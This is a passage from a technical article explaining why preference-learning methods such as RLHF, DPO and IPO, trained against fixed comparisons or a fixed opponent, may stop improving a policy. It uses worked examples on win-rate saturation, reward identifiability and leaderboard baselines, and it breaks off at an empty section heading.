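# Why learning from a fixed set of comparisons can stop improving a policy beyond its reference distribution

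## Comparisons, reference policies and four ways improvement can stop

Preference learning trains a language model to favour the kinds of responses that win comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and then to imitate example answers. Judgements are expensive, so developers often collect them once and reuse them. A recurring claim is that a model trained against an unchanging set of responses cannot become much better than those responses. Several arguments support this claim, and they apply to different training methods and imply different stopping points.

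### What a comparison records

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, gives two responses to a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. Response B drafts a polite apology with an explanation and a new date. This section adds an invented response C, which does what B does but first asks what caused the delay and fits the draft to the answer.

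A comparison dataset holds rows such as "for this prompt, B beat A". *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes four parts that produce each row: a distribution of prompts, a source for one response, a source for the other (often the same model), and a judge who picks each response with some probability. Whoever builds the dataset chooses the prompts and both sources, but the judge's verdict comes from outside.

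The row doesn't record how much better B is. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes training a large model on comparisons in which some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones and others were far worse, though all carried the same label. The missing information matters most when a model has to choose between improvements on different prompts, for instance fixing a factual error in one response or improving the style of another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm using only "which is better" labels can reliably find the model that people would prefer overall. As a remedy, they collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for one response over another.

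The row also doesn't record how good either response is. B can beat A when both are excellent or when both are useless. If nobody sampled a third response, C, it doesn't appear in any row.

### Rewards, win rates and two training methods

The usual way to get from labels to quantities is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a number for the response's quality, and assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

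P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 0, 2 and 4. Then B beats A with probability 0.88, and C beats A with probability 0.98. Many verdicts on the same pair therefore give information about the size of the reward gap, but only because the model assumes a particular link between the gap and how often each option wins. Adding 10 to all three rewards would change none of these probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

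The assumption can also be false, because the average preferences of several judges can form a cycle that no assignment of rewards reproduces. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three judges, each of whom ranks three responses consistently. Two of the three judges prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

A language model gives each possible response to a prompt some probability, and in this role it is called a policy. Write π for the learned policy, the one in training, and μ for the comparison distribution, the distribution of responses against which, or among which, judges state preferences. The win rate of π against μ is the probability that a response from π beats a response from μ:

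win rate(π, μ) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

E stands for an average, here over prompts as well. The expected reward of π is E[r(x, y)], which involves no opponent. Suppose μ produces A and B half the time each. A policy that always answers B has a win rate of 0.69 and an expected reward of 2; one that always answers C has a win rate of 0.93 and an expected reward of 4. Both measures rank C above B, but a win rate cannot exceed 1, while expected reward has no upper limit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that under Bradley–Terry, averaging the log-odds of winning instead of the probability gives the expected reward minus a constant.

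Training rarely maximises either quantity alone. Developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood when preference learning began. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over responses y.

It is zero when the policies agree and large when π often gives responses that π_ref seldom gives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines it with a learned reward. In the standard version, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in three phases, developers first train a model to imitate good answers. They then sample pairs of responses from that model, collect verdicts, and fit a reward model r to them by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Last, they let the policy write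 new responses and adjust it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from π_ref. Let π_ref give A, B and C the probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Always answering B then has a KL divergence of 0.80 from π_ref, and always answering C has one of 3.00. With β = 1, always answering B scores 1.20 and always answering C scores 1.00. With β = 0.1, the scores are 1.92 and 3.70, so the ranking reverses. (The exact optimum is a reweighted π_ref, given by a closed formula.) A strong penalty can thus keep a policy near its starting point even when the reward is perfectly accurate. When improvement stalls in an experiment, researchers have to rule out this explanation before attributing the stall to the comparisons.

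Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the formula for the optimal policy can be turned round to express reward differences through the policy's own probabilities. The quantity that takes the place of the reward difference is β times the margin,

m = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ),

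which measures how much more π favours the chosen over the rejected response than π_ref does. DPO minimises the average of −log σ(βm) over the dataset. The policy writes nothing during this process; training only changes the probabilities it gives to responses already in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues restate the conditions under which DPO and RLHF have the same optimum: the Bradley–Terry model must fit the preferences perfectly, and the reward model must be the best possible fit.

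### Three things called "the reference"

Much confusion about where training stops comes from the word "reference". Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use "reference policy" both for the distribution that generates the pairs and for the distribution in the KL penalty, although they give them different symbols. A third common meaning is a target of imitation, which is a distribution of responses that training is meant to reproduce. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers has such a target, because it minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the examples, and that average is lowest when π equals the distribution the examples came from.

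The comparison distribution determines which responses the policy has to beat, or which responses are judged. The reference policy determines which departures are penalized. An imitation target is different because training aims only to match it.

In textbook set-ups, μ and π_ref are the same. The outline of DPO begins by sampling both responses from π_ref, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which trains a policy to beat an opponent μ, describes that opponent as "usually the same as" π_ref. In practice they can differ, because developers like to reuse public datasets and the model that wrote the responses may be unavailable. When it is, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a substitute π_ref to imitate the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch but does not remove it.

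Sometimes the three are unrelated. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference pairs in which Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from another developer, wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model from the same family about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. The model in training wrote neither. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data contained 125,000 of these pairs, along with 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 from longer conversations. The labels in the Qwen pairs rest on the rule of thumb that the larger model writes the better answer. The Olmo team built these pairs because training on the stronger responses alone was no longer effective, and pairing them with worse ones restored a useful signal. A response that no longer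 helps as a target of imitation can therefore still help as the chosen response in a comparison.

### Fixed pairs and a fixed opponent

"Never changing the comparisons" describes two set-ups. With fixed pairs, developers collect the responses and a judge labels them before training starts, and no judge sees anything the learned policy writes afterwards. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a simple version with one prompt, K candidate responses and a table of the probabilities that each response beats each of the others. Both responses in a pair are drawn independently from a sampling distribution μ. They assume that μ gives every candidate some probability, which simplifies the mathematics but excludes the case in which the best response never appears in the data.

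With a fixed opponent, judging continues throughout training, but one response in every comparison comes from the same μ. In *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the judge is a language model that can reason in writing before it gives a verdict. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the judge compares each of them with a few stored "anchor" responses from a reference policy. The policy's reward depends on how its responses rank against the anchors. Part of the appeal is that m responses and n anchors need only about m × n verdicts. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses a related arrangement in which the verdicts are used to refit the reward model. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from π_ref, so μ and π_ref are the same distribution.

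Which arguments apply depends on whether the opponent or the set of pairs is fixed. Against a fixed opponent, the judge sees whatever new kind of response the policy produces, so a lack of verdicts on good responses isn't the problem. Progress may still be hard to detect, because a policy that already wins nearly every comparison can't raise its win rate much, even if it improves. With fixed pairs, the policy may have learned to separate every chosen response from its rejected partner without anyone having checked what it now writes.

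Some methods fall partly on each side of this distinction. Standard RLHF trains its reward model on fixed pairs, but its policy writes new responses, which the reward model scores by generalising from those pairs. Identity preference optimisation (IPO; Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues) aims to maximise the win rate against μ minus a KL penalty, but estimates everything from fixed pairs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes IPO as using offline data and as "optimizing against a fixed opponent". An argument about the objective and an argument about the data can both apply to a method like IPO.

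### Four versions of the claim

The claim examined here is that a policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons stops improving once its responses are as good as those in the comparisons, or only slightly better. This claim has four versions.

1. The objective is flat, or nearly flat, above the reference. Response C already beats A 98.2% of the time, and a response with two more points of reward would beat it 99.8% of the time, so a large gain in quality hardly moves the win rate; this shrinking of the signal near its maximum is called saturation. Some designers want it: Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reshape the reward so that, at β = 1, raising the chance of beating a good reference response from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies a response's relative probability by about 1.01, where the raw reward would multiply it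 by about 10.

2. The objective is optimal at the reference. Supervised fine-tuning is a matching objective of this kind, and so is self-play fine-tuning, for which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, prove that the optimum is reached only when the policy equals the data distribution. A policy that moved past its target would score worse.

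3. The loss on fixed pairs is satisfied early. DPO's loss on a pair starts at 0.69, when π equals π_ref, and has fallen to 0.02 by the time βm reaches 4, after which that pair has little further effect on training. The margin can grow this far without the chosen response becoming more likely: the Nemotron engineers saw the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses fall together while the gap between them widened.

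4. The data contain nothing about better responses. This is a failure of coverage, the extent to which the compared responses include those that a better policy would produce. Zeng and colleagues give a toy case with three responses and a single labelled pair, in which DPO's loss is equally low however the policy divides its probability between the winner and the response that no pair contains.

The matching version is the only one in which improvement stops at the reference's own quality. Saturation gradually slows the improvement of a policy that is already well ahead of μ. A loss that is satisfied early can leave a policy at any quality, including below that of the chosen responses it trained on. Poor coverage doesn't set a stopping level either, because the policy may drift towards a better or worse response that nobody compared, and the labels can't be used to tell which.

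## What a win rate against fixed responses stops measuring

Saturation is easiest to study in identity preference optimisation (IPO), because its objective contains only a win rate against μ and a penalty for diverging from π_ref. Suppose developers know every preference probability exactly, instead of estimating it from fixed pairs. If the training signal still fades as the policy improves, the objective must be the cause, because no data is missing.

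### The objective and its optimum

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives that apply some non-decreasing function Ψ to each preference probability before averaging. IPO is the case in which Ψ changes nothing, so it maximises

E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

The coefficient τ plays the part of β in RLHF.

The best policy under this objective has a closed formula. Take a single prompt, and let w(y) be the probability that response y beats a response from μ. The objective is then

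Σ π(y) w(y) − τ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Dividing by τ doesn't change which policy is best. Since w(y)/τ is the logarithm of exp(w(y)/τ), the two sums combine into one:

−Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ)] ).

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it, which gives a proper probability distribution π*. The whole expression then equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, so the maximum lies where the KL divergence is zero. That happens at π = π*, where

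π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) gives this formula as the best response to a fixed opponent, alongside the one for RLHF. The two have the same form, except that RLHF has a reward r(x, y) where IPO has w(y). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly presents IPO as RLHF with an unusual reward, the win rate against π_ref. This assumes that μ and π_ref are the same. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) keeps them separate, and in its version of the formula π_ref is a direct factor, while μ appears only inside w.

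Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, separate μ from the distribution that supplies the response pairs for training. In their gradient formula, the training pairs affect how quickly the policy corrects each error, and μ affects the optimum it reaches. The entire contribution of μ to that optimum is therefore one number between 0 and 1 for each response.

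This limits how far the optimum can depart from π_ref. For any two responses,

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × exp( (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ ).

At τ = 1, the last factor cannot exceed e, about 2.72, however much better y is. If y′ is on a par with μ (w(y′) = 0.5), the factor cannot exceed 1.65. The corresponding factor in RLHF has no such limit.

### A worked example

Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds, τ = 1, every response from μ has reward 0, and the policy chooses among four responses with rewards 0, 2, 4 and 8. The table gives each response's win probability and its weight, which is the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies π_ref's odds of that response against the reward-0 response. It also gives both values against an opponent with reward 4. The last column gives the weights for an objective that uses the reward itself, with the same coefficient.

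| Reward | Win probability, μ at 0 | Weight, μ at 0 | Win probability, μ at 4 | Weight, μ at 4 | Weight, reward objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.46 | 0.119 | 1.11 | 7.39 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.62 | 0.500 | 1.62 | 54.6 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 1.65 | 0.982 | 2.62 | 2,981 |

With μ at reward 0, the win-rate optimum favours a response with reward 8 over one with reward 4 by a factor of only 1.02. Under the reward objective, the factor is 54.6. Moving μ up to reward 4 raises the win-rate factor from 1.02 to 1.62, even though the two responses are the same.

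If π_ref gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25, its expected reward is 3.5. The IPO optimum against the weak opponent has an expected reward of 3.94 and produces the best response 29% of the time. Against the stronger opponent, those figures are 4.67 and 41%. The optimum of the reward objective has an expected reward of 7.91 and produces the best response 98% of the time.

Part of the contrast with the reward objective comes from the difference in units, because a coefficient of 1 is a heavy penalty on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing changes within the win rate is fairer. Against the weak opponent, raising the reward from 0 to 2 adds 0.381 to the win probability, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds 0.018, which is about 22 times less for twice the increase in reward.

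Lowering τ can't repair this imbalance, because no single value suits both the lower and upper ends of the reward scale. For the optimum to favour reward 8 over reward 4 by a factor of 54.6, τ would have to fall to about 0.0044. The optimum would then favour reward 4 over reward 0 by a factor of roughly 10^47, so the penalty would barely restrain the policy at the lower end.

### Where the signal is strongest

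The general rule comes from the slope of the logistic function. Let Δ be a response's lead in reward over an opponent. The rate at which its win probability rises with reward is

σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

This is 0.25 at a lead of Δ = 0, 0.105 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. At large leads it is close to e^(−Δ), so each further point of reward divides it by about 2.7.

The slope is largest at parity, where the policy is exactly as good as μ. The objective's signal is therefore strongest there, so IPO doesn't stop at the reference's quality, contrary to the simple version of the claim. But win probability can rise by only 0.5 above parity, and the first four points of reward account for 96% of that increase.

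The slope is equally small when a policy is far behind its opponent, so a much stronger opponent is a poor choice for a weak policy. In the table, raising μ from 0 to 4 shrinks the win-rate gap between rewards 0 and 2 from 0.381 to 0.101, but widens the gap between rewards 4 and 8.

Real comparison distributions contain responses of mixed quality, and the slope of the win rate against a mixture is the average of the slopes against its parts. A few strong responses can therefore preserve much of the signal, so how early the win rate saturates depends on the best responses as well as the average. For example, if every response from μ has reward 0, the difference in win probability between rewards 4 and 8 is 0.018. If one in ten has reward 8 instead, the difference is 0.064.

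### Labels without noise

Bradley–Terry assumes that judges sometimes choose the worse response, so the win probability never reaches 1. If the better response always wins instead, w(y) is the share of μ's responses that are worse than y, plus half the share that are equally good. Once y beats everything in μ, w(y) equals 1, its maximum. In the worked example, rewards 2, 4 and 8 would all have w = 1 against an opponent at reward 0. Because the objective is flat across these responses, the optimum would keep them in the same proportions as π_ref. Even an infinite number of comparisons with μ would give no reason to prefer reward 8 to reward 2.

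The objective still has some slope within the range of quality that μ covers. The difference in w between two responses is the share of μ's responses whose quality lies between theirs, with responses that tie with either one counting half. If μ writes such a response once in 10,000 attempts, the difference is 0.0001. So if μ writes something excellent only very occasionally, the objective is nearly flat at that level of quality.

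A more reliable judge makes a weak opponent less useful. In the Bradley–Terry model, making the judge more reliable is equivalent to multiplying all rewards by a constant greater than 1. Doubling them reduces the difference in win probability between the responses with rewards of 4 and 8 from 0.018 to 0.0003. A weak opponent wins only when the judge makes a random mistake, and the frequency of those wins is the only evidence of how far ahead the policy is.

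Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues chose a bounded objective for a reason that also involves noiseless labels. In their example, the first of two responses always beats the second, and π_ref and μ both give each response a probability of 1/2. Each response ties with itself, so the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, and the IPO optimum gives the better response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)). That is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1, so τ still controls how far the policy moves. RLHF and DPO correspond to taking Ψ as the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which is infinite when q = 1. Their optimum gives the losing response zero probability at every τ, so the penalty has no effect.

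Small samples can produce the same failure by chance. If one response truly beats another 80% of the time, it will win all of three independent comparisons about half the time. The estimated probability is then 1 and the estimated log-odds are infinite, whereas an objective that saturates stays bounded.

The choice of Ψ therefore depends on how much one trusts probabilities near 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues find it undesirable that log-odds reward a small rise near 1 as much as a larger rise near 0.5. In the worked example, log-odds treat the rise from 0.982 to 0.9997 as equal to the rise from 0.5 to 0.982. If Bradley–Terry holds and the probabilities are accurate, this is correct, because each rise represents four points of reward. If the 0.9997 comes from a few labels, it is mostly an artefact of the sample. A Ψ that saturates limits the effect of such artefacts, but it also gives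 less weight to real improvements, especially for policies far ahead of μ.

### Why preference data lead to a win rate

Zhang and Ranganath offer a theoretical reason for using win rates in spite of their ceiling. They ask which ways of scoring a model rely only on what preference data contain, and they impose two requirements:

- **Preference consistency.** With one prompt, one possible response from the model and one from the opponent, the score must be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that the model's response wins.
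- **Prevalence consistency.** If the prompts, the model's responses or the opponent's responses come from a mixture of two distributions, the score must be the same mixture of the two separate scores.

They prove that a score meets both requirements if and only if it has the form

E[h(P(y ≻ y′ | x))], averaged over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses.

The proof starts with the case of one prompt and one response on each side, where preference consistency determines the score. Any discrete distribution is a mixture of such cases, so prevalence consistency then determines the score for all other discrete distributions.

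The theorem excludes some common measures, including accuracy on a stored set of pairs, which doesn't depend on how often the model would write the responses in those pairs. Average reward qualifies only under Bradley–Terry, where it amounts to the log-odds version of the win rate.

The theorem leaves the function h open, and h determines whether the score saturates. Against a μ at reward 0, the scores of models at rewards 4 and 8 differ by 0.018 if h is the identity. The difference is also 0.018 if h is the logarithm, because the logarithm has a slope of about 1 when win rates are close to 1. If h is the log-odds, the difference is 4. A score based on preference data can therefore avoid a ceiling, but every score the theorem permits still requires choosing an opponent to compare the model with. Removing the opponent requires an extra assumption about how preferences arise, such as Bradley–Terry.

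One can also dispute the requirement of prevalence consistency, which means averaging, because Horwitz and colleagues argue that averages hide failures. Two policies can both have a win rate of 0.9 even if one wins 90% of its comparisons on every prompt and the other always wins on nine prompts out of ten and always loses on the tenth. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with measures of risk that give bad outcomes extra weight, which Zhang and Ranganath's definition doesn't allow. This problem is different from saturation, but the two can occur together. A policy with a win rate near the ceiling may be excellent on every prompt, or excellent on most and poor on a few.

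### If every opponent has the same optimum, why does μ matter?

Zhang and Ranganath also prove a result that seems to undermine the argument from saturation. Under Bradley–Terry with finite rewards and no KL penalty, the best policies are the same for every μ and every strictly increasing h, namely those that always give a response with the highest possible reward. This is because σ(r − r′) rises with r whatever the opponent's reward r′ is, so a better response has a higher win probability against any opponent. In the worked example, a policy that always gives the reward-8 response has a win rate of 0.9997 against the weak μ, and no other policy matches it.

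This limits the claim. Under these conditions, a fixed opponent does not restrict how good the best policy can be, and maximising the win rate exactly would give an equally good policy whether μ is terrible or excellent. But the theorem covers only how policies are ranked, and training also depends on the size of the differences between them.

The KL penalty trades win rate against distance from π_ref, so a small advantage in win rate can justify only a small departure. Suppose π_ref writes a reward-8 response one-thousandth as often as a reward-4 response. If the fixed responses μ have reward 0, the optimal policy favors the reward-8 response only when the penalty weight τ is below 0.0026. If they have reward 4, τ must be below 0.070. If the objective were reward instead of win rate, τ would only need to be below about 0.58.

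Sampling noise also makes strong policies harder to tell apart when the opponent is weak. Suppose a developer compares a policy at reward 4 and a policy at reward 8 with μ, and wants the gap between their win rates to be at least twice its standard error. This takes about 5 comparisons per policy if μ is at reward 4, but about 230 if μ is at reward 0. With μ still at reward 0, telling reward 8 from reward 12 takes about 12,600. If the judge also reverses 2% of its verdicts at random, the requirement for telling reward 4 from reward 8 rises from about 230 to nearly 780, because accidental losses outnumber those that reflect quality.

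Training also stops after a finite number of steps, so the size of the gradient matters. For a policy that divides its probability between responses with rewards 4 and 8, the expected gradient is proportional to the difference between their scores. That difference is about 227 times smaller when the score is the win rate against the weak μ than when it is the reward. A higher learning rate can compensate for a small gradient, but not for one that is small relative to its noise, because it scales both.

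Finally, the theorem assumes that the model can represent a perfect policy. A real model has limited capacity and may have to improve on one prompt at the expense of another. Suppose it can raise the reward of its response either from 4 to 8 on one prompt or from 0 to 1 on another. Against an opponent whose responses have reward 0 on both prompts, the first change adds 0.018 to the win probability and the second adds 0.231. But the first change adds more to expected reward, 4 compared with 1. Here μ and h change which policy is best even without a KL penalty or noise.

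Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8b on two public preference datasets, using a trained judge model both to relabel the data and to measure win rates against the starting model. They varied h (identity, logarithm or log-odds), the strength of the KL penalty, and the way they estimated preferences. No h was consistently better than the others. The training loss predicted the final win rate much better than any of these choices did, so they concluded that how well the objective is optimised matters more than which objective is used.

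The policies in these experiments were still close to their opponent, with win rates from about 34% to 70% across the 72 combinations. If we treat each policy as having a single quality, a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.85 points of reward. At that point, the slope of the win rate with respect to reward is 0.21, against a maximum of 0.25. The win rate had hardly begun to saturate, so the experiments can't show how the three versions of h would compare for a policy that wins 98% of the time.

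### When μ changes which response ranks first

When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a poor choice of μ compresses the differences between good responses but keeps them in the right order. Otherwise, it can also change the order. In their one-prompt model, Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed μ covering every response, there are preference probabilities for which one response beats each of the others more than half the time but IPO doesn't rank it first.

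The paper's clearest example ranks the responses strictly by quality. Response 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, while each of the others almost always beats any response ranked below it. The next table sets these probabilities at 0.55 and 0.95 respectively, and shows the win rates when μ puts nearly all its probability on a single response.

| Response | μ nearly all response 2 | μ nearly all response 3 | μ nearly all response 4 |
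|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With a uniform π_ref, the IPO optimum ranks response 1 first, second or third depending on which response dominates μ. Preferences like these could arise if 55% of judges love the style of response 1 and always choose it, while the other 45% always reject it. Response 2 wins almost every comparison against a weak opponent, so the objective scores it above response 1 when μ is weak, even though a majority prefers response 1 to response 2. A weak μ therefore favors responses that rarely lose to a bad one, and these aren't necessarily the best responses.

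Chen and colleagues identify a condition that prevents such reversals. They call preferences strongly transitive if, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this condition. The preferences in the table above don't, because response 4 loses to response 1 only 55% of the time but loses to response 2 95% of the time. If preferences are strongly transitive and π_ref is uniform, IPO keeps the correct order for every μ.

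They also prove that a suitable μ can always rank the majority favourite first. They concentrate μ on that favourite, which ties with itself at 0.5, while every other response by definition wins less than half the time against it. This requires a comparison distribution made up mostly of the best response, which is what training was supposed to find. Choosing μ freely isn't always enough to recover the full ranking. They give a table of four responses with a clear order that no μ covering all four can reproduce.

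For strongly transitive preferences, a further theorem shows that shifting μ towards better responses widens the gap between two responses if the better one's advantage is concentrated against strong opponents. This matches the earlier worked example, where moving μ up widened the gap between rewards 4 and 8 and narrowed the gap between 0 and 2. Chen and colleagues treat the widening as a risk, because the policy concentrates on a few top responses and loses diversity. The same widening is also why a better opponent helps a developer who wants to keep improving a strong policy.

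These problems extend beyond IPO and the KL penalty. *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) considers the objective without a penalty and shows by counterexample that the best policy can depend on both Ψ and the comparison distribution. This dependence disappears if the transformed preference is a difference between two separate scores, as it is for log-odds under Bradley–Terry. For DPO, Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum is the same for every μ with full coverage if and only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Otherwise, more labels from the same μ make the estimate more precise but don't remove its dependence on μ.

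It is less clear how often real preferences break these conditions. Chen and colleagues used human ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset, to build tables of four responses each, and kept 4,924 that were strongly transitive and 118 that contained cycles. These counts are weak evidence because the researchers picked at random which rated attribute would decide each comparison and used the logistic function to turn score differences into probabilities. They also left out tables that fell into neither group, such as the one in the example above.

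### Leaderboards with a fixed baseline

The same problem can also occur on public leaderboards, which involve no training. *AlpacaEval* has a language model judge whether each system's answers are better than those of a single baseline, originally text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. On one version of the leaderboard, GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%, with standard errors of about one point.

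GPT-4's win rate is only seven points higher than Claude's. If each system had a single quality level and the Bradley–Terry model held, these win rates would imply that GPT-4 beats Claude in 73% of direct comparisons. Under the same assumptions, a system as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 is ahead of Claude would score only about three points higher than GPT-4.

The benchmark's developers changed the baseline. According to the *alpaca eval* package page, AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. The new baseline has also aged. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that, as of October 2026, the official leaderboard had last changed on 27 December 2024 and included no leading models from 2025 or 2026. The test remains available, and EvalScope's *AlpacaEval2.0* documentation still describes comparisons with the stored GPT-4 Turbo answers.

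In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 baselines on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a similar benchmark, by how well the resulting rankings agreed with human ones. The best and worst systems made poor baselines, as expected from a slope that is small at large leads and large deficits. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. They also calculated how many prompts a reliable comparison needs, and found that benchmarks of the usual size are too small to separate closely matched systems.

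## Whether a fitted reward recovers absolute quality

Standard RLHF fits a reward to the comparisons and maximises that reward, which has no upper limit, whereas a win rate against fixed responses saturates. With an accurate fit, replacing a reward-4 response with a reward-8 one gains four points however weak μ is. This is the main objection to the saturation argument, and it is correct as long as preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are enough comparisons to estimate the reward gaps, and the reward model is accurate on responses unlike those that judges compared.

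### How the comparison distribution cancels

The algebra is short, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use it to connect RLHF and DPO to their general objective. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that y beats y′ (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) are e^(r(y) − r(y′)). The logarithm of the odds is therefore r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents y′ from μ gives

E[log-odds that y beats y′] = r(y) − E[r(y′)].

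The last term is the average reward of μ's responses, which is the same for every y. In the formula for the optimal policy it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, and that factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − E[r(y′)]) / β ) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ).

The optimum depends on π_ref but not on μ. In the earlier worked example, the log-odds of the reward-4 and reward-8 responses differ by 4 whether μ is at reward 0 or at reward 4, so RLHF favours the reward-8 response by the same factor in both cases.

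RLHF doesn't compute these averages explicitly, but fitting the reward has the same effect. If y wins a share q of its comparisons with y′, the loss −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), averaged over those comparisons, is lowest where σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = q, so the fitted gap is the log-odds of q. The log-odds greatly magnify differences between probabilities near 1, so win rates of 0.999 and 0.9999 are 2.3 points of reward apart. The objective no longer saturates, but the fitted gap now depends on estimating the win rate accurately to the third and fourth decimal places.

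### Judges who sometimes slip

Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that judges record the wrong winner 2% of the time for every pair. A response that should win with probability P is then recorded as the winner with probability 0.02 + 0.96P. This probability never exceeds 0.98, so its log-odds never exceed 3.89.

Against an opponent at reward 0, the fitted leads of the reward-4 and reward-8 responses are 3.25 and 3.88, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 0.62. At β = 1, RLHF then favours the better response by a factor of only 1.9. If judges compare the two directly, the fitted gap is 3.25 and the factor is 26. A small departure from Bradley–Terry therefore brings back both the saturation and the dependence on μ. A developer could include the error rate in the model, but would have to know it very precisely, because the reward-8 response wins 97.97% of its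 recorded comparisons with the weak opponent and an infinitely good one would win 98%.

Even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, the reward gap between two responses measures how reliably judges prefer one, not how much better it is. If two drafts of an email differ only in a misspelt name, nearly every judge will choose the correct one, and the reward gap will be large. A draft with a much better approach might win only 70% of the time, a gap of 0.85, because some judges dislike its tone. In their work on reshaping rewards, Wang and colleagues make a similar point with three responses. The second is a big improvement on the first and the third is only marginally better than the second, yet Bradley–Terry rewards treat the two steps alike.

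### Why rewards are known only up to a constant

Under Bradley–Terry, preference probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so no number of comparisons can reveal a constant C(x) added to all the rewards for prompt x.

C(x) doesn't change the KL-penalised optimum, because it cancels in the same way as the average reward of μ. It also doesn't change how two policies rank on the same prompts. But it means that a fitted reward recovers only differences in quality between responses to the same prompt, not absolute quality. A reward of 6 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better for its prompt, and a high reward doesn't show that a response is good enough.

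Comparisons can also leave some reward differences undetermined. Suppose the data for one prompt compare response A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D. Adding the same number to the rewards of C and D then leaves the fit unchanged. A developer can have this problem after combining old comparisons between weak responses with new comparisons between strong ones. If no pairs link the two groups, the fitted reward gap between them depends entirely on how the reward model generalises.

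### How much data a large gap needs

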